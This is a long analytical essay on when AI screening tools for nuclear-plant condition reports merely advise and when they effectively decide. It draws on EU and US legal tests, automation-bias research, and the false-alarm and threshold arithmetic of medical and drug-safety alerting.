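At Ringhals, an analyst still judged whatever the tool flagged. Some plants have gone further and let a tool process some condition reports without human screening. Utility G did this for the fifth of reports its classifier was most confident about. At a plant with 10,000 reports a year, that would leave 2,000 that no screener reads.

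The classifier isn't advisory for those 2,000 reports, however accurate it is. If it rated the severity of 1 percent of them too low, that would be 20 reports a year, which may be fewer than people would get wrong, judging by EPRI's estimate of human accuracy. Letting the tool decide could then be the better choice. But the plant would have to defend that choice with the tool's measured error rate on reports of this kind, and couldn't answer a question about a missed pump leak by pointing to the screening committee.

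Whether a classifier informs or decides depends largely on what happens to a report after it is scored. A report that the classifier closes usually gets no further attention, but when it routes a report to the pump engineers, it chooses who will look and an engineer still judges the leak. A wrong route may delay that judgment by a few days, which is more tolerable for a slow drip than for a bearing that is running dry. Plants can also turn routing into closing without intending to. For example, a classifier may send reports to a queue named "no action required" that staff open only when an auditor asks for it, so those reports are effectively closed.

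When software fills in the severity, priority and owner on a form and a committee confirms them, the tool is advisory only for the fields that a member actually considers. For example, the software chooses the owner if the committee debates the severity but accepts the suggested owner without considering it.

### A ranked list longer than anyone can read

A tool that only ranks reports can still determine which ones people read. Ranking seems the safest arrangement because the tool puts the most worrying reports at the top without hiding or closing any. But suppose it ranks 300 reports a week and the reviewers have ten hours between them. At six minutes per report, they read only the first 100. In a holiday week, when they have six hours, they read only the first 60.

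Reviewers read a report ranked 80th in the ordinary week but not in the holiday week, although its score is the same. The list therefore has a threshold, like any other flagging tool, but nobody chose it. The threshold depends on staffing, how many reports colleagues file and how long the first few take to review. Nobody can state the tool's sensitivity, because it changes with the threshold from week to week.

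Reviewers have time for only 100 reports, so the ranking decides which ones go unread. This can work better than reading reports in order of arrival, which would leave just as many unread and is a poor guide to danger. But a ranking systematically leaves out the same kinds of reports. If the tool scores terse reports low, an operator who writes "found oil, wiped up" will be near the bottom every week, whereas in order of arrival his reports would have the same chance of being read as anyone else's.

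### Four legal tests

Courts and lawmakers have also had to distinguish tools that inform from tools that decide, because a company could otherwise escape the rules on automated decisions by calling its output a recommendation. Four tests from Europe and the United States are useful here. Each depends on a different fact about how people use a tool, though none was written for condition reports and most do not bind a nuclear plant.

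**Does the decision draw strongly on the score?** In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

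The court rejected this argument that the score was only advisory. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision affects them significantly. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score counts as the decision. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the bank's decision and the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that the ruling applied even though people at the banks took part. The ruling rests on the German court's account of how the banks behaved, so it might not apply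 to a lender that often departed from the score.

The GDPR rule covers every sector, but it applies only to decisions about individual people, not to decisions about equipment such as pumps. It could matter to a plant that scored its own workers. The court's reasoning is more widely useful, because a plant can apply it by counting how many of the reports the tool left unflagged were acted on anyway. If almost none were, the plant is drawing strongly on the absence of a flag.

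The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, including those for certain uses in eight listed areas, among them employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment. Systems that profile individuals cannot qualify for the exemption.

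The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. A provider can't obtain the exemption just by requiring human involvement. Sorting documents by type and detecting duplicates count as procedural, but scoring or ranking documents, or labeling them "useful" or "less useful", does not, because this affects the assessment that follows. Searching and indexing count as preparation, but evaluating the specific case does not.

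By this standard, a tool that screens scans before an analyst sees them would materially influence the outcome, and so would a long ranked list. But the Commission accepts systems that flag errors in finished human work as an improvement of that work. The same software might have met the condition if the Ringhals analysts had read all the data first and then run the tool to see what they had missed, though it would then have saved them no time.

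The Ringhals tool falls outside this part of the Act. The draft guidelines exclude safety components in nuclear energy production from the critical infrastructure category, although the electrical parts of a nuclear plant may fall within it. For water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital infrastructure, a system is high-risk only if it is a *safety component*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) redefined that term in July as a component meant to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them.

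The Commission's examples show how hard this is to apply to advisory tools. The draft lists detecting worn parts as a possible safety function, but excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. It also excludes a tool that warns a grid control center of coming outages, partly because the tool is only one precaution among several and partly because a mistaken warning would not create an outage. The second reason holds for false alarms, but a miss, when operators expect a warning and none comes, is the more worrying error.

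The European Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding. The July regulation postponed the duties they concern to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

**Can the user independently review the basis?** Since 2016, a US federal statute has exempted some *clinical decision support* software from regulation as a medical device. The software must serve health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) last revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It now generally tolerates software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

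A flag on a condition report passes the test fairly easily because the reviewer can read the report, and a good display also shows which words or measurements raised the score. A classifier that closes reports fails because nobody reviews them first. The screening tool is harder to judge. Analysts can open any unflagged scan, but the tool gives them no reason to pick a particular one, and checking them all would defeat its purpose. The American statute avoids this problem for medical scans by denying the exemption to software that analyzes medical images or signals. If the Ringhals tool read ultrasound scans of patients, it would have to meet the rules for medical devices even if doctors reviewed its output.

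In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which governs federal agencies' own use of AI. It treats a use as *high-impact* if the output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must then take precautions that include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. An output can be "a principal basis" without being the only one, so an agency can't avoid the high-impact label merely by showing that its staff also considered other information.

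Applied to the three hard cases, the four tests mostly agree.

| Test | Scans that a screening tool leaves unflagged | Reports that a classifier closes | Unread part of a ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws strongly on the score (GDPR) | Yes, once analysts stop rereading them | Yes | Yes |
| Materially influences the outcome (AI Act) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User can independently review the basis (FDA) | In principle | No | In principle, given more time |
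| Principal basis for the decision (OMB) | Yes, once analysts stop rereading them | Yes | Yes, together with staff time |

The FDA's test gives the odd answers because it concerns what users are able to do, while the GDPR and OMB tests concern what they actually rely on. A vendor can design a tool to meet the FDA's condition by providing open data and clear explanations. Whether people draw strongly on the output depends on the workplace and can change within days, as it did at Ringhals. An operator who relies on a vendor's assurance that a tool is advisory knows at most that the tool meets the FDA's condition.

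Of the four, only OMB's test applies directly to American nuclear regulation, and it covers the NRC's own tools. One example is the companion that sorts sections of a power uprate application into three bins. If the project manager reads each section and treats the bin as a suggestion, the output is hardly a principal basis for a decision. If sections in the lowest bin get a lighter review because the tool put them there, the output is arguably a principal basis for a decision about safety.

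NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About AI* explains that the agency considers how licensees, such as nuclear plants, use AI in activities that its existing rules cover, and does not regulate AI as a standalone technology. One of those rules requires plants to correct conditions adverse to quality, whichever method they use to sort their reports. If a classifier closes the report of a leak that later disables the pump, the plant has missed the condition, just as it would have if an engineer had closed the report.

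## The argument for offline advisory use, premise by premise

The case for offline advisory tools is strongest when a plant changes nothing else. Suppose it keeps its screening committee, tests and inspections as they are, and adds a tool that rereads old condition reports and flags some for an engineer. People will still find every problem they would have found without the tool. It may help them find more, and at worst it wastes some of the engineer's time. The full argument has five premises.

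1. Safety information goes unread because there is too much of it.
2. The tool finds useful items that people miss, or finds them sooner.
3. A mistake is recoverable, because a person and a delay stand between the output and any action.
4. The existing safeguards remain in place.
5. A named person remains responsible.

If all five premises hold, the tool adds a benefit at little risk. Much of the evidence for and against them comes from medicine and laboratory experiments.

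### Too much to read

At American plants, a manager and then the screeners read and judge each new condition report. The overload comes later, when somebody has to compare a new report with thousands of old ones. Idaho National Laboratory's finding that plants look for trends by hand supports the premise. But a figure such as 10,000 reports a year measures only how much there is to read, not how many important things people miss.

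In breast screening, two radiologists often read each mammogram, but the German program still detected only about 70 to 72 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The premise is therefore too narrow. People also overlook things in material they have read, which strengthens the case for a tool.

A plant may not be able to hire more readers instead of using a tool. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a shortage of experienced breast radiologists that makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries, and nuclear plants are short of engineers too. A better objection to the tool is that most unread material is harmless, so more reading helps only if the tool picks the right items.

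### Finding what people miss

The best evidence that a tool can do this comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The software helped radiologists detect cancers and determined whether one or two of them read each examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the standard group. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both, so the higher detection did not come with more false alarms.

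The trial counted a cancer as missed if it was found between two screenings or within two years of the last one. These *interval cancers* occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that screening in the same trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent with AI.

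AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 surfaced afterward. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably ones that would not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some might never have caused harm, which would make them overdiagnoses. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. The extra cancers also raise the headline sensitivity figure, because each one found increases the percentage even if it replaces no miss. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78 percent.

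The same thing could happen at a plant. A tool might find 40 more real oil leaks, but the plant is safer only if at least one of them would eventually have caused a safety problem.

Other tools have found more cancers but also raised more false alarms. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation on about 116,000 cases, AI detected 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.5 for the first human reader. But the AI would have recalled 6.5 percent of the women for further tests, compared with 5.5 percent for the human, which is ten more recalls per 1,000 women for about two more cancers. Many people would accept that tradeoff in cancer screening, but it might be harder to justify when inspecting sidewalks for cracks.

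Spotting a suspicious area in an image is also a narrower task than working out what a problem means. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They scored 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent. Current models are much stronger, but the doctors gained almost nothing even from a model that already outperformed them. Ranking the significance of a pump leak is more like diagnosing a written case than reading a mammogram.

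The reported benefit of the NRC's tools is shorter reviews. Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, credited AI in June with shortening licensing reviews by months, as Graham reported in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (2026). That saving doesn't show whether safety improved, since staff could finish sooner by finding the right precedent faster or by reading less of the application. The NRC could test which is happening by planting errors in an old application and giving it to reviewers with and without the tool. The Swedish trial is persuasive because it measured detection as well as workload.

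### Time to catch a mistake

An offline tool can't open a valve, so if it wrongly flags a healthy pump, an engineer has hours or days to find the error. This is an advantage over automation that acts at once, but it depends on how well people notice the tool's errors.

Psychologists have long suspected that the more automation does for people, the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea, which rests on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. A higher degree of automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked, but with worse performance when it failed and poorer *situation awareness*, meaning people's grasp of what was going on.

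The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. Across all the experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 when people had to take over after a failure. In the experiments where automation moved from analyzing information to selecting an action, the correlations were +0.68 and −0.90. A tool that flags the pump leak only analyzes information, which is safer than proposing a severity level, because that counts as selecting an action. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, and most of the 18 experiments used mainly students as participants.

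Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with licensed reactor crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear simulator with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected decline in handling failures did not appear. In an earlier paper, they had argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers should not expect predictions from simple experiments to apply to complex systems.

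Wickens and his colleagues reply that the study did not test the effect properly. The software guided crews through tests of a pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve in that system failed. One would expect a working assistant to help with a broken valve, so the result can't show what crews do when the assistant is wrong. The study also had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a difference. Its test of awareness asked crews which readings were important, not what the readings were. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

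The objection about the valve seems right insofar as the simulator study does not answer the main question. Still, students doing simple tasks are a poor guide to how an experienced engineer treats a doubtful flag, and Wickens and his colleagues call the question open for real work settings.

These experiments also concern live tasks, in which people have to take over quickly. An offline tool gives people more time, but the extra time helps only if something prompts them to use it. If the tool falsely flags a leak, an engineer inspects the pump, finds an old stain and closes the matter. If it misses a real leak, nothing prompts anyone to inspect the pump, and the bearing keeps losing oil. False alarms are therefore much easier to recover from than misses. The argument for offline use can allow for this as long as another check might still find the leak.

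### Safeguards that shrink

The fourth premise is therefore the most important. As long as every earlier check continues, a miss by the tool leaves the plant no worse off than before. This can change quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a screening committee recognizes 90 of every 100 serious reports, a tool flags 80, and the two make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Serious reports caught, out of 100 |
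|---|---|
| Committee reads everything, without a tool | 90 |
| Committee reads everything, and the tool also flags | 98 |
| Smaller committee catches only 70 alone, and the tool also flags | 94 |
| Full committee reads only what the tool flags | 72 |

In the second arrangement, the tool catches 8 of the 10 reports that the committee misses. In the last, the committee can recognize only 90 percent of the 80 reports it receives. The same software, with the same accuracy, has turned from an extra check into a filter. (A tool trained on the committee's old decisions probably shares some of its blind spots. That would make 98 and 94 too high and 72 somewhat too low, but the last arrangement would still catch fewer than the committee did alone.)

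This can happen without any manager deciding to remove a safeguard. For example, a plant might not replace a screener who retires, because the tool has made the work lighter. The committee might then meet once a week instead of daily, and with less time it might start with the flagged reports and often not reach the others. The savings that MIRACLE's developers promise make such steps likely, and a plant that cuts its screeners to get those savings no longer has all its earlier checks. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, note that some proposed uses of AI aim to reduce the workforce, although the industry has long regarded workers as an essential safety system.

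A check can also weaken while the same people keep doing it. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI assistance became routine and 22.4 percent afterward. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so the drop may have another cause. But if the doctors did lose skill by using AI, the screeners a plant keeps could also become less able to do the job alone.

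Margins in the plant can also shrink. *Nuclear News* reports that participants in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. The benefit in that case comes from giving up some of the margin that would have absorbed an error.

The Swedish trial is the best answer to these worries, because it removed a safeguard and still did well. The software sent examinations with a low or intermediate risk to one radiologist, and only those with a high risk to two. Most of the saving in work came from dropping the second reader. So it can be reasonable to remove a check if somebody has measured the results without it. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested the design that the premise describes. Both radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion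 even when neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional reading. Because this design keeps every earlier check, it does not save the radiologists' first two readings.

### A named person

The last premise mostly holds in law. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), confirms that an operator may hand some governance tasks to suppliers but remains legally accountable. American plant operators also remain responsible under the NRC's rules, whatever software they use.

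But the person named on a form may not have been able to prevent the mistake. An engineer can answer for a flag she judged, but if the tool never showed her the report that described the leak, she can only explain that she relied on the tool. Somebody else chose the threshold, and the vendor may know more than the plant about when the model fails. ONR warns that intellectual property questions can arise when operators ask suppliers for evidence about their products. It expects operators to have enough expertise of their own to judge what they buy, but notes that such expertise is currently scarce in the nuclear sector.

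Sánchez similarly argues that in medicine, an unassisted diagnosis belongs to an identifiable clinician, but with an AI tool, accountability is spread among developers, the hospital and the user. Operators and regulators might both benefit from seeing real-time plant data, but participants in the nuclear agency's exercise recognized that this could shift legal responsibility toward the regulator. After an accident, people might well ask why a regulator who could see the warning did nothing.

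Keeping one person responsible is still worthwhile because it gives that person a reason to check and the authority to stop. But they also need the time and information to use that authority.

### Three positions on nuclear AI

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, oppose using language models to write nuclear licensing documents. They argue that the purpose of writing a safety case, the structured argument that a plant is safe, is to help those responsible for the risks understand and control them. If software speeds up the writing, those people may not gain that understanding. They add that fluent text can hide small errors and omissions, that even experts may trust it too readily (automation bias), and that checking it thoroughly could take longer than writing it. They also cite a review by NASA researchers Graydon and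 Lehman, which found no substantiated evidence that language models could write such safety arguments adequately and warned that automation might set the human up to fail.

Some of the evidence Guerra and Khlaaf cite is dated. The accuracy figures come from models of 2024 and 2025, and a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues at the research group METR found that AI tools from early that year made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. The argument about understanding doesn't depend on those figures. An engineer who signs a flawless safety case he couldn't have written is still poorly prepared when the plant behaves unexpectedly. But the argument applies less to a tool that only flags problems. If the NRC's companion flags that an application omits pool cooling, the reviewer still has to think about pool cooling. The argument applies more if she reads only the parts the tool picked,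 when she would once have read the whole application.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's group was more favorable, although it studied live monitoring rather than offline use. Its members saw possible gains in safety margins, earlier fault detection and lower costs. They also recorded fears that workers would lose their skills or their jobs. For high-stakes decisions, they thought an AI that could explain its output was not enough, and they wanted several different barriers to remain. Options included checking the output against fixed rules or a physical model, and using AI only as a second analysis beside the conventional one. They also suggested tight limits to stop a model from working outside the conditions it was trained on.

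ONR's seven-month project with operators and other regulators aimed at a "responsible and gradual shift" toward AI uses with more autonomy and greater consequences if they fail. ONR considers it a success that the participants explored more ambitious options than the industry first proposed. It found no fundamental reason the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation, though it adds that the report is not a formal regulatory position and that much depends on the detailed design.

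One of these uses is weld inspection. Today a person examines X-ray images for pores and other defects that could let radioactive material leak. Under the proposal, one AI component would sort the images into "cleared" and "with defects", and a second would decide which defects need action. A radiographer would review only samples of the AI's decisions. In another passage of the report, the radiographer would review every image with a serious defect and sample only the cleared ones. The estimated saving is about £20 million for a typical new plant.

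The target is the industry's current standard, which is to detect 90 percent of serious defects with 95 percent confidence. Detecting all 29 defects in a test of 29 would demonstrate this, by the same arithmetic as for the Ringhals test. But ONR points out that serious defects are scarce because manufacturing quality is high, so developers may need artificial examples or data from elsewhere. A tool that just met the target would still miss one serious defect in ten, and people would recheck only a sample of the images it cleared.

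A second use leaves more of the decision to people. A camera would film drops of radioactive sludge, and software would estimate how runny the sludge is and advise an operator how far to fill a storage container, but a qualified person would make the final decision. In a third use, software would pick out particular items from mixed waste, and a separate radiation detector would verify them. The existing manual process puts no items in the wrong category, while the software currently detects about 80 percent of the items it should. As ONR describes it, the detector checks the items that the software has identified, so it is better suited to catching false alarms than missed items.

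ONR's reply to such concerns is to begin with strict controls, measure both kinds of error in early operation, and relax only the controls that prove needlessly burdensome. This is a reasonable way to gain experience with a new tool, but it requires people to keep examining a good share of the items the software passed over, because otherwise nobody will know how many it missed.

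## False alarms: why rare problems produce them and what they cost

A tool can classify 95 percent of reports correctly and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. This happens when real problems are rare, because even a small error rate on thousands of harmless reports produces many false alarms. Serious problems are rare at a well-run plant, so its reviewers should expect most flags to be false. Whether that matters depends on the consequences of each false alarm and of missing a real problem.

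### From accuracy to yield

Suppose a plant files 10,000 condition reports in a year, 100 of them serious, and its tool has 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity.

| | Serious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The yield is 95 ÷ 590, or 16 percent, so about five flags in six are false alarms. If only 10 of the reports are serious, the tool will flag 9.5 of them on average, along with about 500 harmless ones, and the yield falls to about 2 percent. The software is the same in both cases. The general formula is:

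yield = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The same calculation is easier in odds. Before the tool runs, the odds that a report is serious are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. The odds become 19 to 99, which is again 16 percent. Raising the sensitivity to 100 percent increases the multiplier only from 19 to 20, but raising the specificity to 99 percent increases it to 95 and the yield to 49 percent.

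Hospitals have measured all of these quantities for software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area while the software ran without showing its alerts to staff. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 percent of the stays. The software had a sensitivity of 62 percent and a specificity of 87.6 percent, which gave a yield of 14.5 percent, or about six false alarms for every true one.

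A higher base rate doesn't guarantee a higher yield, though. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, but the yield was 14 percent in the older group and 23 percent in the younger one. At the same threshold, specificity was 68 percent in the older group and 99 percent in the younger one, probably because many older patients have other illnesses that resemble sepsis. Similarly, an aging pump might have more real faults than a new one but also many more harmless reports that look like faults.

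The base rate also depends on where the tool sits in the process. The safest arrangement is to keep the screening committee and have the tool reread the reports the committee passed as harmless. If the committee has already caught 90 of the 100 serious reports, only 10 remain among about 9,900, and the yield of the second reading is about 2 percent. Because this arrangement gives reviewers the fewest real problems per flag, a manager who judges the tool by its yield may be tempted to put it ahead of the committee instead.

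### Cheap checks and expensive ones

A low yield is tolerable when each check takes little time. The next table shows the staff time needed in the two examples, using invented times for three kinds of check.

| Check on each flag | Total hours, 100 serious reports | Hours per serious report found | Total hours, 10 serious reports | Hours per serious report found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the report (6 minutes) | 59 | 0.6 | 51 | 5 |
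| Look up the equipment's history and call the writer (1 hour) | 590 | 6 | 509 | 54 |
| Inspect the equipment (8 hours) | 4,720 | 50 | 4,072 | 430 |

If each flag takes six minutes to review, even a yield of 2 percent means only about five hours of work for each serious report found. Most plant operators would gladly spend that time to learn about a failing emergency pump. The same yield means 430 hours of work per serious report, nearly a quarter of an engineer's working year, if each flag takes eight hours.

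In practice, reviewers check flagged reports in stages. They can dismiss the request to repaint the floor after reading one sentence, and only doubtful cases need a phone call or a visit to the pump. The total work therefore depends less on the number of false alarms than on how many still look doubtful after the first reading. A classifier trained on report text tends to produce false alarms that read like serious problems, which are harder to dismiss than random ones.

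### Choosing the threshold

A plant can reduce its false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more real problems. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, describes this tradeoff. Plotted separately, the tool's scores for harmless reports and for serious ones form two humps that partly overlap. The distance between their centers, in standard deviations, is called *d′* (pronounced "d prime") and measures how well the tool can tell the two kinds of report apart. The threshold is a vertical line across both humps. Moving the line doesn't change *d′*, so adjusting the threshold alone can't reduce both false alarms and missed problems.

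If both humps have the usual bell shape and the same width, a tool with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity has a *d′* of about 3.3. The same tool could also use these other thresholds, again with 10,000 reports, 100 of them serious.

| Threshold | Serious reports flagged | Misses | False alarms | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 1,485 | 6% |

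The high threshold has by far the best yield, but it misses 17 serious reports. To choose a threshold, a plant has to judge how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches 12 more serious reports and adds 396 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Going on to the low threshold catches only 4 more and adds another 990 false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 250 times as bad to justify it.

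The same rule applies to a single report. If it has probability *q* of being serious, leaving it unflagged costs *q* times the cost of a miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *q*) times the cost of a false alarm. The plant should flag the report when the first product is larger. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, that means flagging every report with more than a 1 percent chance of being serious. Nearly all the flags just above such a threshold will be false even though the plant has chosen it correctly. (The rule needs honest probabilities, and the scores of most classifiers are somewhat off.)

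Nobody can say exactly how much harm a missed pump leak would do, and it also depends on the other safeguards. A miss does little harm if the next shift will probably notice the oil, but far more if nothing after the tool would have checked the report. A plant that removes its other checks should therefore lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, which uses up some of the staff time it hoped to save.

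In its April 2026 report, ONR describes the same tradeoff for weld inspection. False positives cause extra re-work, and missed defects are a safety risk that calls for other safeguards or closer supervision. ONR wants developers to consider the balance, or *operating point*, when they write the system's requirements. It doesn't specify how much weight to give each kind of error, leaving that to depend on context, consequence and risk. A specification that states only a detection target, such as 90 percent of serious defects, doesn't limit false positives, so a tool could meet it and still flag half of all sound welds.

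### A threshold that moves by accident

A language model's threshold can shift without anyone choosing to move it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five models to check restaurant recommendations written by another AI. Each recommendation either met all the customer's criteria or broke exactly one, such as the budget. When a recommendation broke one, the evidence always included a customer review that revealed the error. The researchers changed only the *trace*, an account of the steps the first AI had supposedly taken, which ranged from nothing to a detailed claim to have verified every criterion.

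A confident trace made the checkers more likely to reject work. In the condition where reviews didn't carry the restaurant's name, a detailed trace cut misses from 1.4 percent to zero but raised false alarms from 39 to 60 percent. Accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent because the models rejected more of both the good and the bad work. Their ability to tell the two apart barely changed (*d′* was 2.4 without a trace and 2.7 with a detailed one).

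Chen and colleagues apply the cost rule to 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. The detailed trace prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Many safety managers would readily accept that ratio, but it holds only when half the recommendations are flawed. If 1 percent were flawed, the same error rates would prevent 0.14 misses and add about 208 false alarms, and the break-even ratio would be roughly 1,500. A break-even ratio calculated on a balanced test set therefore doesn't apply to a plant's reports if flaws are rarer there.

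Some of the false alarms occurred because the reviews didn't name the restaurants, so the models often couldn't tell which one a complaint was about. This accounted for about 60 percent of the reasons they gave for rejecting good recommendations. Naming the restaurant removed that reason, but false alarms still rose with the detail of the trace in three of the five models. The other two, both made by Anthropic, changed little. For the model with the most false alarms, stated confidence didn't help identify them. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

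The study covers only 19 tasks, and because the evidence of each error was always in view, it can't show whether a confident trace would hide a subtler error. It still gives plants a reason to be careful with tools that check documents. Such a tool might raise more flags on a license application containing statements that every item was verified than on a terse application of the same quality.

### Yields in practice

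EPRI's survey of utilities gave accuracy figures for their screening tools but no yields. Of the fields that have measured yields, drug safety is the most like a plant's corrective action program, because both start with reports from people who can't be sure what they saw.

The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) describes a database that received nearly 1.8 million reports of suspected side effects in 2025. Software turned them into 14,555 statistical summaries covering 2,799 active substances, and staff at the agency and national authorities screened the summaries. The agency reviewed 1,201 *potential signals* in detail, each a drug paired with a possible side effect. It found them through this screening, the scientific literature and other regulators' warnings.

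| Outcome of the agency's review | Potential signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed as not valid | 894 | 74.4% |
| Monitored | 99 | 8.2% |
| Still under review | 175 | 14.6% |
| Assessed by the safety committee | 33 | 2.7% |

The yield at this stage was therefore about 3 percent, and it was much the same the year before. The safety committee's own assessments went very differently. It assessed 60 signals in 2025, the agency's 33 and another 27 from national authorities. It was still working on 21 of them at the end of the year. Of the other 39, 26 led to new product information and one, about elderly people hospitalized after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a wider review. Only 12 needed nothing more than routine monitoring. About 70 percent of the committee's completed assessments thus led to some action. The agency can live with a yield of 3 percent at the first stage because a small team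 absorbs the false alarms before they reach the committee. (Closing a signal doesn't prove that the drug is harmless, and these figures can't show how many side effects the screening missed.)

Drug companies also screened the database in a pilot that began in February 2018. By the end of 2025 they had sent in 61 separate notifications, of which 13 were valid and one became a confirmed signal. The EU has since dropped the requirement to submit such notifications.

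The sepsis software in the Boston study comes from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a critical evaluation of the software's first version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* gives their result for admitted patients as a sensitivity of 33 percent and a yield of 12 percent, so the software missed two cases in three and most of its alerts were false. The researchers and Epic disagreed partly about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on a definition based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The same alert can be true under one definition and false under another, as can a flagged oil leak.

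Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold in each one so that the software caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

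| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold needed (score from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Yield per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

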